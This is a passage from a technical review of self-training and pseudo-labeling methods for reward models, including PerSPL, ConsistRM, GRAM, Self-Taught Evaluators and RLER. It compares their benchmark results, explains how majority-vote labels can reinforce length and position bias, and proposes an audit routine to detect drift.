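Xu and colleagues compared PerSPL with seven other methods on four benchmarks. Seen users took part in the main training, and unseen users supplied only a few comparisons afterward. Two benchmarks, PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2, used simulated users. Each PersonalLLM user was a random mix of ten reward models, and each HelpSteer2 user was a set of weights on human ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The other two, Reddit TLDR (summaries) and Chatbot Arena (conversations), contain real people's choices.

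The strongest competitors were LoRe, which uses the same kind of trainable layer without unlabeled responses, and MRM, which learns a starting point that adapts quickly to each user. The table shows the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

| Benchmark | PerSPL, seen | PerSPL, unseen | Best other method, seen | Best other method, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 95.7 | 95.5 | 94.6 (LoRe) | 94.0 (LoRe) |
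| HelpSteer2 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 70.7 (MRM) | 70.9 (MRM) |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 labels per seen user | 70.7 | 70.1 | 70.0 (MRM) | 69.8 (MRM) |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 labels per seen user | 70.9 | 70.3 | 70.0 (MRM) | 69.6 (MRM) |
| Chatbot Arena | 83.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 (LoRe) | 78.4 (LoRe) |

PerSPL came first every time, usually by about a point or less. Its lead was largest on Chatbot Arena, at 1.7 points for seen users and 2.7 for unseen ones, but that test had only 38 people and 571 comparisons. The reported confidence intervals exclude zero, but the five runs split the same 38 people into seen and unseen users in different ways, so the intervals are weak evidence of how PerSPL would do with other people. The Skywork reward model that supplies PerSPL's features already scored 80.3% and 76.9% on Chatbot Arena with no personal labels, so much of the accuracy came from preference data collected earlier.

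### What the unlabeled responses contributed

Many design choices could explain a higher score than LoRe or MRM. To isolate the effect of the pseudo-labels, Xu and colleagues trained versions with and without them, and with and without centering. The table gives the accuracy of each version for seen users. Users in the second column have more varied preferences than those in the first.

| Training | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, varied users | Reddit, 100 labels | Reddit, 150 labels |
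|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| Labels and centering | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Labels and pseudo-labels | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| All three | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Pseudo-labels made the reward model 2.9 to 6.5 points less accurate without centering and 0.5 to 1.8 points more accurate with it. Centering on its own had almost no effect, as expected if it mainly affects comparisons between prompts. These results are strong evidence that the ambiguity harms pseudo-labeling, and that developers who check only how well a model ranks pairs will miss the problem.

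For unseen users, the gain from pseudo-labels ranged from 0.0 to 0.6 points, and three of the four confidence intervals included zero. Xu and colleagues did not run this comparison on Chatbot Arena, so how much of PerSPL's lead there came from the unlabeled responses is unclear.

It is also unclear whether centering helps by making the pseudo-labels more accurate. On HelpSteer2, centering raised accuracy among the most confident tenth of candidate labels by 2.2 percentage points. On Reddit, where omitting centering did the most harm, an approximate version of the same measure fell by 1.2 points with centering, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

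Leaving out doubtful responses made little difference on HelpSteer2 with varied users, where cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9 changed overall accuracy by at most 0.3 points. A cut-off of 0.5, which labels practically every response, was only 0.19 points less accurate than the 0.6 used in the main experiments. The human labels kept 70% of the weight in these runs, which may have limited the harm from wrong pseudo-labels.

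### Noisy labels and unfamiliar writers

When Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the preference labels in HelpSteer2, PerSPL led MRM by 5.1 points, and when they flipped 50%, it led by 6.7. At 50%, the labels contain no information about what a user prefers, so the lead must have another cause. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo-labels, because it compares PerSPL with a different method rather than with PerSPL trained without unlabeled data. The number of labels affected the lead less. PerSPL led by 0.8 to 1.1 points with 50, 100 or 200 labeled pairs per seen user.

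The experiment with unfamiliar language models, described earlier, isolates the effect of the unlabeled data. The small average gain from an entirely unfamiliar pool came from seen users, whose accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.9%. Accuracy for unseen users fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.5%. The unfamiliar models were Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4 Turbo is closely related to GPT-4o, one of the familiar models. A pool of human writing, or of text from much weaker models, would be a harder test.

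## Reward models that write judgments and label by vote

A generative reward model can write a different critique and reach a different verdict each time it judges the same pair, so a single run doesn't reliably show its usual verdict. Developers can run the model several times on each pair and use the majority verdict as the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to reach the majority verdict.

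### How a vote becomes a label

The share of runs that reach the most common verdict serves as the model's confidence. If six of eight runs pick the first response, the confidence is 75%. The probability of the final letter in a single run is less informative, because by then the model has usually argued for one response and gives that response's letter a probability near 1.

With enough runs, the vote settles on the verdict the model gives more than half the time, so voting removes sampling randomness but doesn't change the model's usual verdict. Eight runs leave some randomness. If the model picks the first response 60% of the time, a vote over eight runs favors the first response in 59% of cases, favors the second in 17%, and ties in the rest.

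Models that write critiques also need a different training method. SSRM trains the model to output the right letter, but no one has written a correct critique for these models to copy. ConsistRM and the plain voting method it is compared with use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes a run more likely if its reward is above the average for the same pair and less likely if it is below.

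In the earlier translation example, response B is slightly more accurate. If the model picks A in five of eight critiques for its smoother wording, and picks B in the other three because A contains a mistake, the majority label is A, which is wrong. Critiques that picked A get a reward of +1 and those that picked B get −1, so the average is +0.25. The rewards for the five wrong critiques are 0.75 above the average and those for the three right ones are 1.25 below it, so training makes the model more likely to prefer smooth wording over accuracy.

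When all eight runs agree, every reward equals the average, and the vote has no effect. The model therefore learns only from pairs on which the runs disagree, where the label is least certain. A confidence threshold, by contrast, excludes those pairs.

### How ConsistRM combines current and past votes

*ConsistRM* adds the pair's earlier pseudo-labels to the current vote. Write −1 for a verdict that the first response is better and +1 for the second. Each time a pair comes up in training,

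current vote = average of the eight verdicts,

past average = average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels (0 if there are none),

pseudo-label = sign of (current vote + past average).

If the sum is exactly zero, the pair gets no label. Each run then receives a reward:

- −5 if its output does not follow the required format;
- +1 if its verdict matches the pseudo-label, and −1 if it does not;
- a bonus of 0.1 if its verdict matches and its critique is among those most similar to the other critiques;
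- 0 if the pair has no label.

To measure similarity, a separate language model turns each critique into a vector, and the bonus depends on how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers reason that critiques are more reliable when they resemble one another. The bonus also lets a unanimous vote affect training, because some runs now score slightly above the average.

In the translation example, response A comes first, so the first vote is (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25 and the pseudo-label is −1, which means A. Suppose the model improves by training on other pairs, and six of the eight runs then pick B. The current vote is +0.5, but the past average is −1. Their sum is −0.5, so the label is still A. Plain majority voting would have corrected the label to B, but ConsistRM rewards the two runs that wrongly pick A and penalizes the six that correctly pick B.

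Under the published algorithm, even a 7–1 vote for B could not change the label. The current vote always lies between −1 and +1, so it can at most cancel a past average of −1. An 8–0 vote for B would bring the sum to zero and leave the pair unlabeled that time. A later vote could reverse the label only after that. Training makes four passes through the data, so most pairs probably keep their first label.

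That first label can rest on very little evidence. The researchers say the zero label keeps low-confidence pairs from dominating training, but on a pair's first appearance only a 4–4 tie produces it. A model that chose at random would still give 73% of pairs a nonzero label. Requiring at least seven matching verdicts would be much stricter.

### What ConsistRM achieved

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba, and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. One of these, JudgeBench, counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the right response in both presentation orders.

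| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Supervised training on human labels | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Plain majority vote | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM came first at both sizes and also beat reinforcement learning on human labels by 1.3 points on Qwen3-14B and 1.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B. These are small differences between single scores. Most of the 4B model's lead came from JudgeBench, where it scored 56.1%, against 51.1% for reinforcement learning on human labels.

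Without the critique bonus, ConsistRM's pseudo-labels did about as well as human labels, half a point better on the smaller model and 0.3 points worse on the larger. The researchers did not combine human labels with the bonus, so the table does not show that pseudo-labels are better. In another run, they removed every pair whose pseudo-label contradicted the human label, and the 8B average fell only from 73.5 to 73.3. All the remaining labels matched the human ones, so the lead over training on human labels must come from something else, possibly the bonus or the absence of pairs on which the model and the annotators disagreed.

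Removing past labels hurt most, lowering the 8B average to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model. Removing the current vote lowered it only to 72.3, even though each pair then keeps the untrained model's label throughout training. This suggests that fixed labels help more than up-to-date ones. Votes by the model in training shift as the model changes, and in the worst case this feedback ends in collapse.

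ConsistRM also appears to have reduced position bias. Averaged over RewardBench and JudgeBench, the untrained 4B model picked the right response in both presentation orders 59.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% after reinforcement learning on human labels and 65.2% after ConsistRM. Better general accuracy can explain part of such a rise, but on RewardBench the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy in both orders also narrowed, from 8.9 points to 6.1, which suggests that the bias itself decreased.

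### Where the unlabeled pairs came from

The researchers used human labels to select ConsistRM's training pairs, although the paper describes the method as training without human annotation. The pairs came from HelpSteer3, a human-labeled dataset. The researchers ran the untrained model eight times on each pair and dropped the pairs on which all eight verdicts matched the human label, a filter that can't be applied to unlabeled pairs. This left 13,236 pairs for the 4B model and 12,098 for the 8B model, each roughly a third of the dataset.

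The filter removes the pairs that the model labels most accurately, so it does not clearly favor ConsistRM. It also makes the reported accuracy of the pseudo-labels hard to interpret. The paper reports 80.25% at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps, but does not specify which pairs were measured. If the model had been right on 80% of the difficult third and on everything the filter removed, it would have agreed with the annotators on well over 90% of HelpSteer3. Neither model came close to that accuracy on any of the five benchmarks, so the figures may describe a different set of pairs.

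### Learning to write the responses first

*GRAM* uses unlabeled responses without assigning pseudo-labels. In the first stage, a language model learns to write both responses to each prompt by minimizing

loss = −log P(response A | prompt) − log P(response B | prompt, response A).

In the second stage, the model learns from labeled pairs to output the letter of the preferred response. The idea is that a model that has already learned how responses to the same prompt vary needs fewer labels to learn which differences people care about. This stage also smooths the labels, using a target of 0.9 for every pair, whereas Kim and colleagues used that target only for doubtful pairs.

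The unlabeled data consisted of 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public preference collection, with the labels hidden. Using Llama-3.1-8B, GRAM scored 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for a model that learned only from labels, without smoothing. Omitting the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points, so most of the improvement came from the unlabeled responses.

The improvement was larger when labels were scarce, and it depended on what the unlabeled pool contained. The researchers first trained models on 100,000 unlabeled pairs of different kinds, then on 5,000 labeled pairs of summaries.

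| First stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General pairs, no summaries | 67.4% |
| General pairs, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Even unrelated responses added almost 11 points. As with SSPO, training on the additional text alone could produce a large gain. Comparing self-training only with training on labeled data alone can therefore overstate the benefit of pseudo-labels, because the unlabeled responses could have improved the model without them. A fairer comparison would include a model first trained to generate the same responses.

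### Adding explanations to pseudo-labels

In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) combined pseudo-labels with written explanations. Explanations written by people cost even more than labels, so the team trained a separate model to write them.

1. Train an explanation model on 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3, which include annotators' written comments. The model reads a pair and its label and explains why the preferred response is better.
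2. Use it to write explanations for 1 million labeled pairs that lack them, and train the first reward model on the results.
3. Have the reward model judge 750,000 unlabeled examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Run it several times on each example and take the majority verdict as the pseudo-label. Keep the 500,000 examples with the highest confidence.
4. Have the explanation model justify each pseudo-label, add the results to the training data and retrain the reward model.
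5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new examples until three rounds are complete, then train once more on the human explanations.

For each pair, the explanation model writes four drafts. The researchers keep the draft with the highest

score = −log P(draft | pair and label) / log P(draft).

This favors drafts that fit the particular pair. A vague draft that praises a response as "clear and helpful" is fairly probable for any pair, so its log-probability might be −40 with the pair and −50 without it, for a score of −0.8. A draft that names a specific mistake might have log-probabilities of −60 with the pair and −120 without it, for a higher score of −0.5.

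The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model, GRAM-R², scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect small differences in content despite differences in style. A generative baseline trained on the same million labels without explanations scored 79.2%. On JudgeBench, GRAM-R² scored 81.0% and the baseline scored 76.9%.

Other results in the paper suggest that most of this improvement came from the explanations, although Wang, Mu and colleagues credit much of it to the unlabeled data. A version that used the labeled pairs and the pseudo-labels without any explanations scored 80.4% on RM-Bench, only 1.2 points above the baseline. When the reward model wrote its own explanations for the unlabeled data, it scored 84.1%, 1.6 points lower than with the separate explanation model. The researchers also trained a version without unlabeled data but show its score only in a chart.

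Another version did not use the million labeled pairs and scored 82.6%, still above the baseline that did. It still relied on human labels, because the explanation model had learned from the 40,500 HelpSteer3 pairs. The quality of the explanations also mattered. In a smaller test with 100,000 labeled pairs, explanations from a trained 14-billion-parameter model led to a score of 74.3%, compared with 64.7% for explanations from GPT-4o, which was only prompted.

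The explanation model writes an argument for whatever label it receives, so when a pseudo-label is wrong, the reward model trains on both the wrong verdict and a plausible argument for it. The researchers discard explanations that are too long or badly formatted, but these checks cannot detect a well-written argument for the worse response. Selecting by confidence helps only if the wrong labels tend to have low confidence. Keeping 500,000 examples per round worked better than 300,000 or 700,000. The researchers attribute this to a balance between too little data and too many errors.

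### Building pairs with a known loser

Developers can also construct pairs so that the better response is known in advance. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer a prompt, then write a slightly different prompt and a good answer to that one. They used this second answer as the worse response to the original prompt. For example, if the original prompt asks how to descale a kettle, the altered one might ask about a coffee machine. A good answer to the altered prompt reads just as well but does not answer the original question. The label is only probably correct, since the second answer may suit both prompts.

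The reward model then judges each pair 15 times. The correct verdict is known from how the pair was made. The researchers keep the critique from one randomly chosen correct run, and they discard the pair if no run was correct. They train a fresh copy of the starting model on the critiques they kept and repeat the process with the new model.

This difference matters most when the model is usually wrong. If two of the 15 runs reach the correct verdict, majority voting assigns the wrong label, whereas this method trains on one of the two correct runs. A model with a 10% chance of being right on a pair will produce at least one correct run in 15 about 79% of the time. However, some correct runs may reach their verdict for a bad reason, and pairs on which every run is wrong drop out of training.

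Five rounds of self-training using 20,582 prompts that call for reasoning raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's RewardBench score from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training the same model on the roughly 10,000 human-labeled pairs in HelpSteer2 gave 85.6% after one round and 87.0% after four. Producing bad responses by altering the prompt gave 83.8% after one round, compared with 80.7% for asking for them directly.

The improvement on human judgments was smaller. Agreement with people on MT-Bench comparisons rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The largest gain on RewardBench was on difficult chat comparisons, from 58.9% to 84.2%. In many of those comparisons, the worse answer responds to a slightly different instruction, much like in the training pairs. The RewardBench score therefore probably overstates how much the model improved at predicting human preferences.

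### Does agreement mean the verdict is right?

Suppose a reward model's individual verdicts are right 70% of the time. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every pair, the majority of eight runs is right 81% of the time, wrong 6% of the time, and tied in the rest. But if it is always right on 70% of pairs and always wrong on the others, every vote is unanimous and the labels are still 70% correct.

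The published results suggest that models repeat many of their errors in every run, since most errors remained after a vote. A vote over 16 runs raised the accuracy of GRAM-R² by only 0.4 points on RM-Bench and 0.6 on JudgeBench. A vote over 32 runs of the model trained by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues raised its agreement with people on MT-Bench from 78.9% to 79.5%. These gains would probably be larger if the single runs used for comparison had sampled more randomly, since the one on MT-Bench always chose the most probable next word.

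Different models are less likely to share errors than repeated samples from one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this on math problems, where the right answers are known. On the MATH-500 benchmark, training a model on its own majority answers added 1.5 points, training on the consensus of other models added 4.5, and training on the correct answers added 5.5. The paper attributes the difference to systematic errors, which repeated sampling reinforces. The consensus of other models is not always better, however. In another of the paper's experiments, it added 8.5 points, while the model's own votes added 9.0.

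Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, also warn that majority voting can reinforce a model's errors and that signals such as voting are poorly suited to open-ended tasks. They instead reward a response according to the probability a separate model assigns to it. The objection about open-ended tasks applies less to a reward model, which chooses between two verdicts even when the responses are open-ended.

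Whether wrong votes do lasting harm may depend on how they are distributed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of training examples share a component, which would not cancel out the way scattered errors partly do. According to the paper, it is unsettled when training without labels works.

Changing the input between runs can expose some shared errors. *JURY-RL* (2026) distinguishes agreement among answers to one prompt from agreement across reworded versions of it. For a reward model, the vote can include both orders of the responses without extra runs. ConsistRM uses the same order for all eight runs. If four runs used each order, a model that always picked whichever response came first would produce a 4–4 tie instead of a unanimous vote.

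## Detecting and limiting errors the model teaches itself

Swapping the order of the responses exposes position bias, but a reward model can have other tendencies that lead to the same wrong verdict every time. Training on those verdicts can strengthen these tendencies, an effect called confirmation bias. Over several rounds, the reward model's preferences can gradually move away from people's, which is called drift. The model's confidence can keep rising while this happens.

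### How a preference for length grows

Drift can easily start with length, because human labels tend to favor longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies even a slight bias in the data. A reward model trained on a small seed set may rely on length because it is easier to recognize than accuracy.

In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 pairs, people would prefer the longer response in 60,000 and the shorter one in 40,000. A seed set of 10,000 pairs has the same proportions. The first reward model overvalues length, so it labels 85% of pairs correctly when the longer response is better, but only 50% when the shorter one is. At a threshold of 0.8, it keeps 45,000 pseudo-labels, of which 38,000 (84%) favor the longer response. The next model trains on these labels, favors length more strongly, and passes that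 bias on when it relabels the pool.

| Labeling round | Model's accuracy | Accuracy when shorter is better | Labels kept | Kept labels favoring the longer response | Kept labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 45,000 | 84% | 80% |
| 2 | 69% | 35% | 64,000 | 92% | 73% |
| 3 | 67% | 24% | 78,000 | 96% | 68% |

The confidence filter contributes to the model's bias toward longer responses. When the shorter response is better, its content raises its score but its length lowers it. These effects partly cancel, so the model's confidence is low and the filter often excludes the pair, even though such pairs could teach the next model not to favor length. The seed labels also lose influence as pseudo-labels are added, falling from 18% of the training set in the first round to 11% in the third.

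Overall accuracy falls by only two points a round, while accuracy on pairs where the shorter response is better falls by half. On a benchmark where the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, the same three models would score 78%, 81% and 82%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would conclude that self-training was working.

Not every loop behaves like this, because retraining corrects scattered errors more easily than systematic ones.

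### How self-training hides disagreement

Confidence filtering also removes pairs on which people disagree. If 55% of people prefer the first response, a well-calibrated model gives it a probability of 0.55, so a threshold of 0.8 excludes the pair.

Hard pseudo-labels also remove disagreement from the remaining pairs. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, 85% of people would prefer response A. If one person labels each pair, about 15 labels will favor B, and a model trained on them will learn a probability near 0.85. If a reward model assigns hard pseudo-labels instead, it will choose A all 100 times, and the next model trained on those labels will learn a probability near 1.

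The average loss on human labels can reveal this change, but accuracy can't because the favored response stays the same. For these pairs, raising the predicted probability from 0.85 to 0.99 increases the loss from 0.42 to 0.70, about the same as always predicting 0.5. Soft labels avoid this problem if the labeling model is well calibrated.

The minority preference may be more than noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews research showing that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label toxic. It also cites evidence that, on subjective tasks, models that preserve individual annotators' perspectives can outperform models trained on majority votes. A reward model that learns only the majority's preference can't represent these differences, and each round of training on hard labels makes its judgments more one-sided.

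### SSRM's scores on difficult chat

He et al. report RewardBench results by category. The scores for Chat Hard, which has 456 pairs, are the most useful for judging whether semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM) reinforced the model's errors.

| Stage | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new training | 53.29 | 50.00 | 53.29 |
| Seed set only | 40.79 | 35.96 | no seed set |
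| Round 1 | 52.85 | 37.06 | 43.20 |
| Round 2 | 64.04 | 37.06 | 38.38 |
| Round 3 | 59.21 | 35.65 | 42.98 |
| All labels | 65.35 | 37.50 | not reported |

PairRM's score on difficult chat fell by 15 points in two rounds, even though its average over all four categories rose by 11. The score ended at 38%, which means the model usually preferred the worse response. A growing preference for longer responses could explain the drop, since the better answers in difficult chat tend to be simpler.

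The decline didn't show in the average because PairRM's safety accuracy rose from 39.8% to 84.1% in the first round. Safety accounts for the entire improvement over three rounds, while the average of the other three categories fell from 64.1% to 63.9%.

These scores don't prove that pseudo-labels caused the decline. He and colleagues did not train PairRM on true labels for the same pairs, so the new data might have lowered the score even with true labels. They also did not report how often the model preferred the longer response. The score recovered by 4.6 points in the third round, which is not what we would expect from a steadily growing bias.

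He and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which ordinary chat favors long answers, difficult chat favors simple ones, and a small model struggles to do well on both. This does not fit PairRM's second round, when its accuracy fell on both.

Gemma-2B's score fell before any self-training, so the pseudo-labels did not cause the decline. They did not fix it either, and even full labeling left the score at about the same level.

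Llama3-8B also got worse after training on its seed set, but two rounds of self-training then raised its score by 23 points, nearly to the level of full labeling. That score fell five points in the third round, while the model's average continued to rise. Of the three models, only PairRM trained without any seed labels, which may have left it more exposed to its own errors. PairRM was also the smallest model and used a different pool, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

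### Models that reward their own answers

More controlled evidence comes from language models that solve problems and reward themselves, usually by majority vote. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, describe the errors in such rewards with three measures:

- The noise rate is the average difference between the reward an answer receives and the reward it should receive.
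- The self-feedback bias is 1 minus the average difference between the reward an answer receives and the one the model's own vote would give it. It equals 1 when rewards simply follow the vote.
- The symmetry bias is the ratio of under-reward to over-reward, minus the ratio that random errors would produce. A negative value means that the model rewards too many wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers two problems eight times each and rewards the majority answer. On the first problem, seven answers are right, so every reward is correct. On the second, five answers share one mistake, two are right and one contains a different mistake. The model rewards the five wrong answers and fails to reward the two right ones. Over both problems, the noise rate is 7/16, or 44%, and the ratio of under-reward to over-reward is 2/5, or 0.4. Since nine of the 16 answers are right, random errors would give a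 ratio of 9/7, or about 1.3. The symmetry bias is the difference between these ratios, about −0.9, and the self-feedback bias is 1.

Tan and colleagues wrote 375,000 arithmetic problems and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them, adding either independent errors or errors that followed the model's own predictions to correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. That level depends on the model and the task, so it can't serve as a limit for preference labels. At the same noise rate, errors that followed the model's predictions did substantially more harm than independent ones.

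Tan and colleagues corrected some of the reward errors during training with majority-vote rewards and found that over-rewarding wrong answers did more harm than under-rewarding right ones.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |

Over-rewarding does more harm than under-rewarding partly because it is at least as common when the majority answer is wrong. But it was also worse in experiments that held the total noise constant. Rewarding a wrong answer pushes the model toward it, whereas failing to reward a right answer only weakens the push toward the right one.

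Majority-vote training also eliminated rare correct answers. The share of the model's answers that were right rose from 41.5% to 57.4% after training, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%.

These experiments apply to reward model retraining only by analogy, because the models in them reward their own answers to problems with verifiable solutions. In a preference pair, a wrong pseudo-label over-rewards one response and under-rewards the other, so the closest equivalent to choosing between those errors is choosing between keeping a wrong label and discarding a right one. If keeping the wrong label is worse, as the analogy suggests, developers should filter strictly where the model's errors are systematic.

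Tan and colleagues' remedy, RLER, pools the votes of several models. The models start as identical copies but train on different problems, so they begin to make different errors. When confidence in the pooled vote is high, each answer's reward depends mostly on whether it matches the majority. Otherwise, the reward depends more on the share of votes the answer received. RLER also trains on fewer majority answers when confidence is low. Finally, it merges the models into one.

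On the arithmetic problems, RLER with four models reached 71.5%, compared with 57.4% for one model's majority vote. Pooling the votes accounted for about ten points of the 14-point gain. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% with RLER, 35.3% with the best other self-rewarding method and 38.9% with verified answers. Outside mathematics, RLER's lead over the best alternative was only 0.3 points. For reward models, these results give some support to keeping pseudo-labels that several models agree on.

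### A checking routine

The held-out human-labeled pairs used to measure calibration can also serve as an audit set for detecting drift after every round. One thousand pairs is a reasonable size and costs about $1,300 at the price Banerjee and colleagues estimated. The developer should divide the pairs by whether the longer response is better, by domain and by difficulty, and should do so before training so that no one chooses the categories to suit the results. Agreement among several annotators is a good measure of difficulty, though it multiplies the cost.

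In the invented pool, the short response is better in about 400 of the 1,000 audit pairs. The first model judges 200 of these correctly and the second judges 140 correctly. Suppose 80 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The standard error of the net change is about the square root of the number of changed verdicts, here 10 pairs, so a loss of 60 is much larger than chance would explain. Across the whole audit set, improvements on other pairs reduce the net loss to 18. If 166 verdicts changed across that set, the standard error is about 13, so a loss of 18 could be due to chance. The breakdown by length therefore detects the problem a round or more before overall accuracy does.

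Four other checks help explain a change in accuracy or catch problems that the audit set misses:

1. Compare average confidence with accuracy on the audit set. In the invented pool, confidence might rise from 74% to 88% over the three labeling rounds while accuracy falls from 71% to 67%.
2. Count the pool labels that flip between rounds and see which way they go. In the same example, the share of labels favoring the longer response rises from 71% to 88%, although people prefer it only 60% of the time. A low number of flips means that the labels have settled, but they may have settled on a mistake.
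3. Judge each audit pair in both orders, if the reward model reads the two responses together. A rising share of verdicts that change with the order indicates growing position bias.
4. Ask people to judge the answers the reward model ranks highest. For 150 prompts, for instance, a language model writes 16 responses each, and the old and new reward models each choose one. Where the choices differ, annotators compare them without knowing which model chose which.

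The last check matters because reinforcement learning favors high-scoring responses, which may differ from those in the audit set. Accuracy on the audit set could therefore improve while the top-ranked answers get worse. Pace and colleagues saw the opposite when they repeated West-of-N, as accuracy fell while the top-ranked answers improved.

The run should stop when accuracy on any of the chosen audit categories falls reliably below that of the seed model or the previous round, even if overall accuracy has risen. Comparing with the seed model catches slow declines that look like chance in each round. A drop of three standard errors is a sensible limit. With ten categories, a limit of two standard errors would stop roughly a fifth of rounds by chance alone. The run should also stop if people clearly prefer the old model's top-ranked answers to the new model's. The other readings should only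 prompt an investigation, because confidence and flips can change for good reasons.

Stopping means returning to the last reward model that passed and finding which pseudo-labels caused the failure. PairRM would probably have failed this test on difficult chat in its first round. Its developers could then have kept the new safety labels, which seemed to help, and examined the rest.

An audit set can't reveal errors that its annotators share with the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction, which averaging would not remove. They have not tested this hypothesis, but it is a reason to collect audit labels at a different time and from different people than the seed labels. To check for errors related to length, a developer can also add artificial pairs, each with a good answer and a copy padded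 with repetition, so that the better response is known without human labeling.

### Human labels, restarts and caps

Human labels in the training set give the model examples that are independent of its own judgment. SSRM reuses the same seed set in every round, but the model has already trained on those pairs, so they may not correct its mistakes elsewhere in the pool. New human labels for some of the pairs about to be kept would be more informative. In the first round of the invented example, a fifth of the kept labels are wrong, so 1,000 new human labels on kept pairs would expose about 200 confident mistakes. Labeling only the pairs the model is unsure about would miss these mistakes, and training on them is how confirmation bias arises.

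Restarting training from the original language model does not remove a bias that the current labels still contain. He et al. restarted PairRM in every round, and its score on difficult chat still fell.

Capping the share of pseudo-labels preserves the seed set's influence. In the third round of the invented example, the longer response is preferred in 92% of the combined training set. Giving human labels and pseudo-labels equal total weight lowers this to 78%, but people prefer the longer response only 60% of the time, so a cap slows drift without stopping it. The right limit is unclear, since Llama3-8B was still improving in SSRM when pseudo-labels made up most of its training set.

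*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, gives some evidence for capping the number of machine-labeled pairs. The study used about 1,200 human-labeled pairs of images and varied the number of pairs labeled by another model. With ordinary DPO, the score on PickScore, an automatic measure of image preference, peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 machine-labeled pairs. It fell to 21.69 with 98,000, slightly below the 21.76 from human labels alone. The differences are small, and the labels came from an outside model rather than the one being trained.

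### Correcting for length

A developer who finds a length bias can try to remove it. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses two methods to keep length bias in a reward model from distorting the selection of training data. One balances the training pairs by length. The other treats the reward as the sum of a quality score and a length score, so the model can learn quality separately from length.

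Balancing can discard much of the data. In the first round of the invented example, only 7,000 of the kept pseudo-labels favor the shorter response. Restoring the seed set's 60:40 split would leave 17,500 of the 45,000 labels, and about a fifth of those favoring the longer response would still be wrong.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier research in which balancing the data and separating length from quality both weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators preferred the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. The paper also argues that reward models rely on several misleading features at once, so suppressing one can make a model rely more on another. Developers should therefore recheck every audit category after correcting for length.

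*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) trains preference models on artificial pairs designed to penalize a biased choice. A developer could use padded answers in such pairs, but would need separate ones for the audit set.

### Correcting the average error

Pham and colleagues use human labels to estimate how much the pseudo-labels distort the training loss, then subtract that distortion. Their loss is

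average loss on pseudo-labels over all pairs + average over human-labeled pairs of (loss on human label − loss on pseudo-label).

Suppose the average loss over all pairs is 0.34 when measured against pseudo-labels. On the human-labeled pairs, the average loss is 0.35 against pseudo-labels and 0.60 against human labels, so the pseudo-labels understate it by 0.25. The corrected loss over all pairs is 0.34 + 0.25 = 0.59. This correction is right on average, however poor the pseudo-labels are, if the human-labeled pairs are a random sample and the labeling model did not train on them.

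The formula gives each human label extra weight. It is equivalent to using the pseudo-label as the target for unlabeled pairs and, for human-labeled pairs,

target = pseudo-label + (all pairs / human-labeled pairs) × (human label − pseudo-label).

If people label a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. A pair with a pseudo-label of 1 and a human label of 0 then has a target of −3. At a predicted probability of 0.9, the slope of the loss is 3.9, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary human label. With 1,200 human labels and 98,000 pseudo-labels, the multiplier is about 83, so a few mistaken human labels could have a large effect.

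In the experiment with 98,000 machine-labeled pairs, the corrected loss gave a PickScore of 21.89, compared with 21.69 for ordinary DPO. With 1,250 human labels and 3,750 pseudo-labels, it scored within 0.05 points of training on 5,000 human labels in all four set-ups. The researchers evaluated the results with automatic measures and an AI judge, not human raters.

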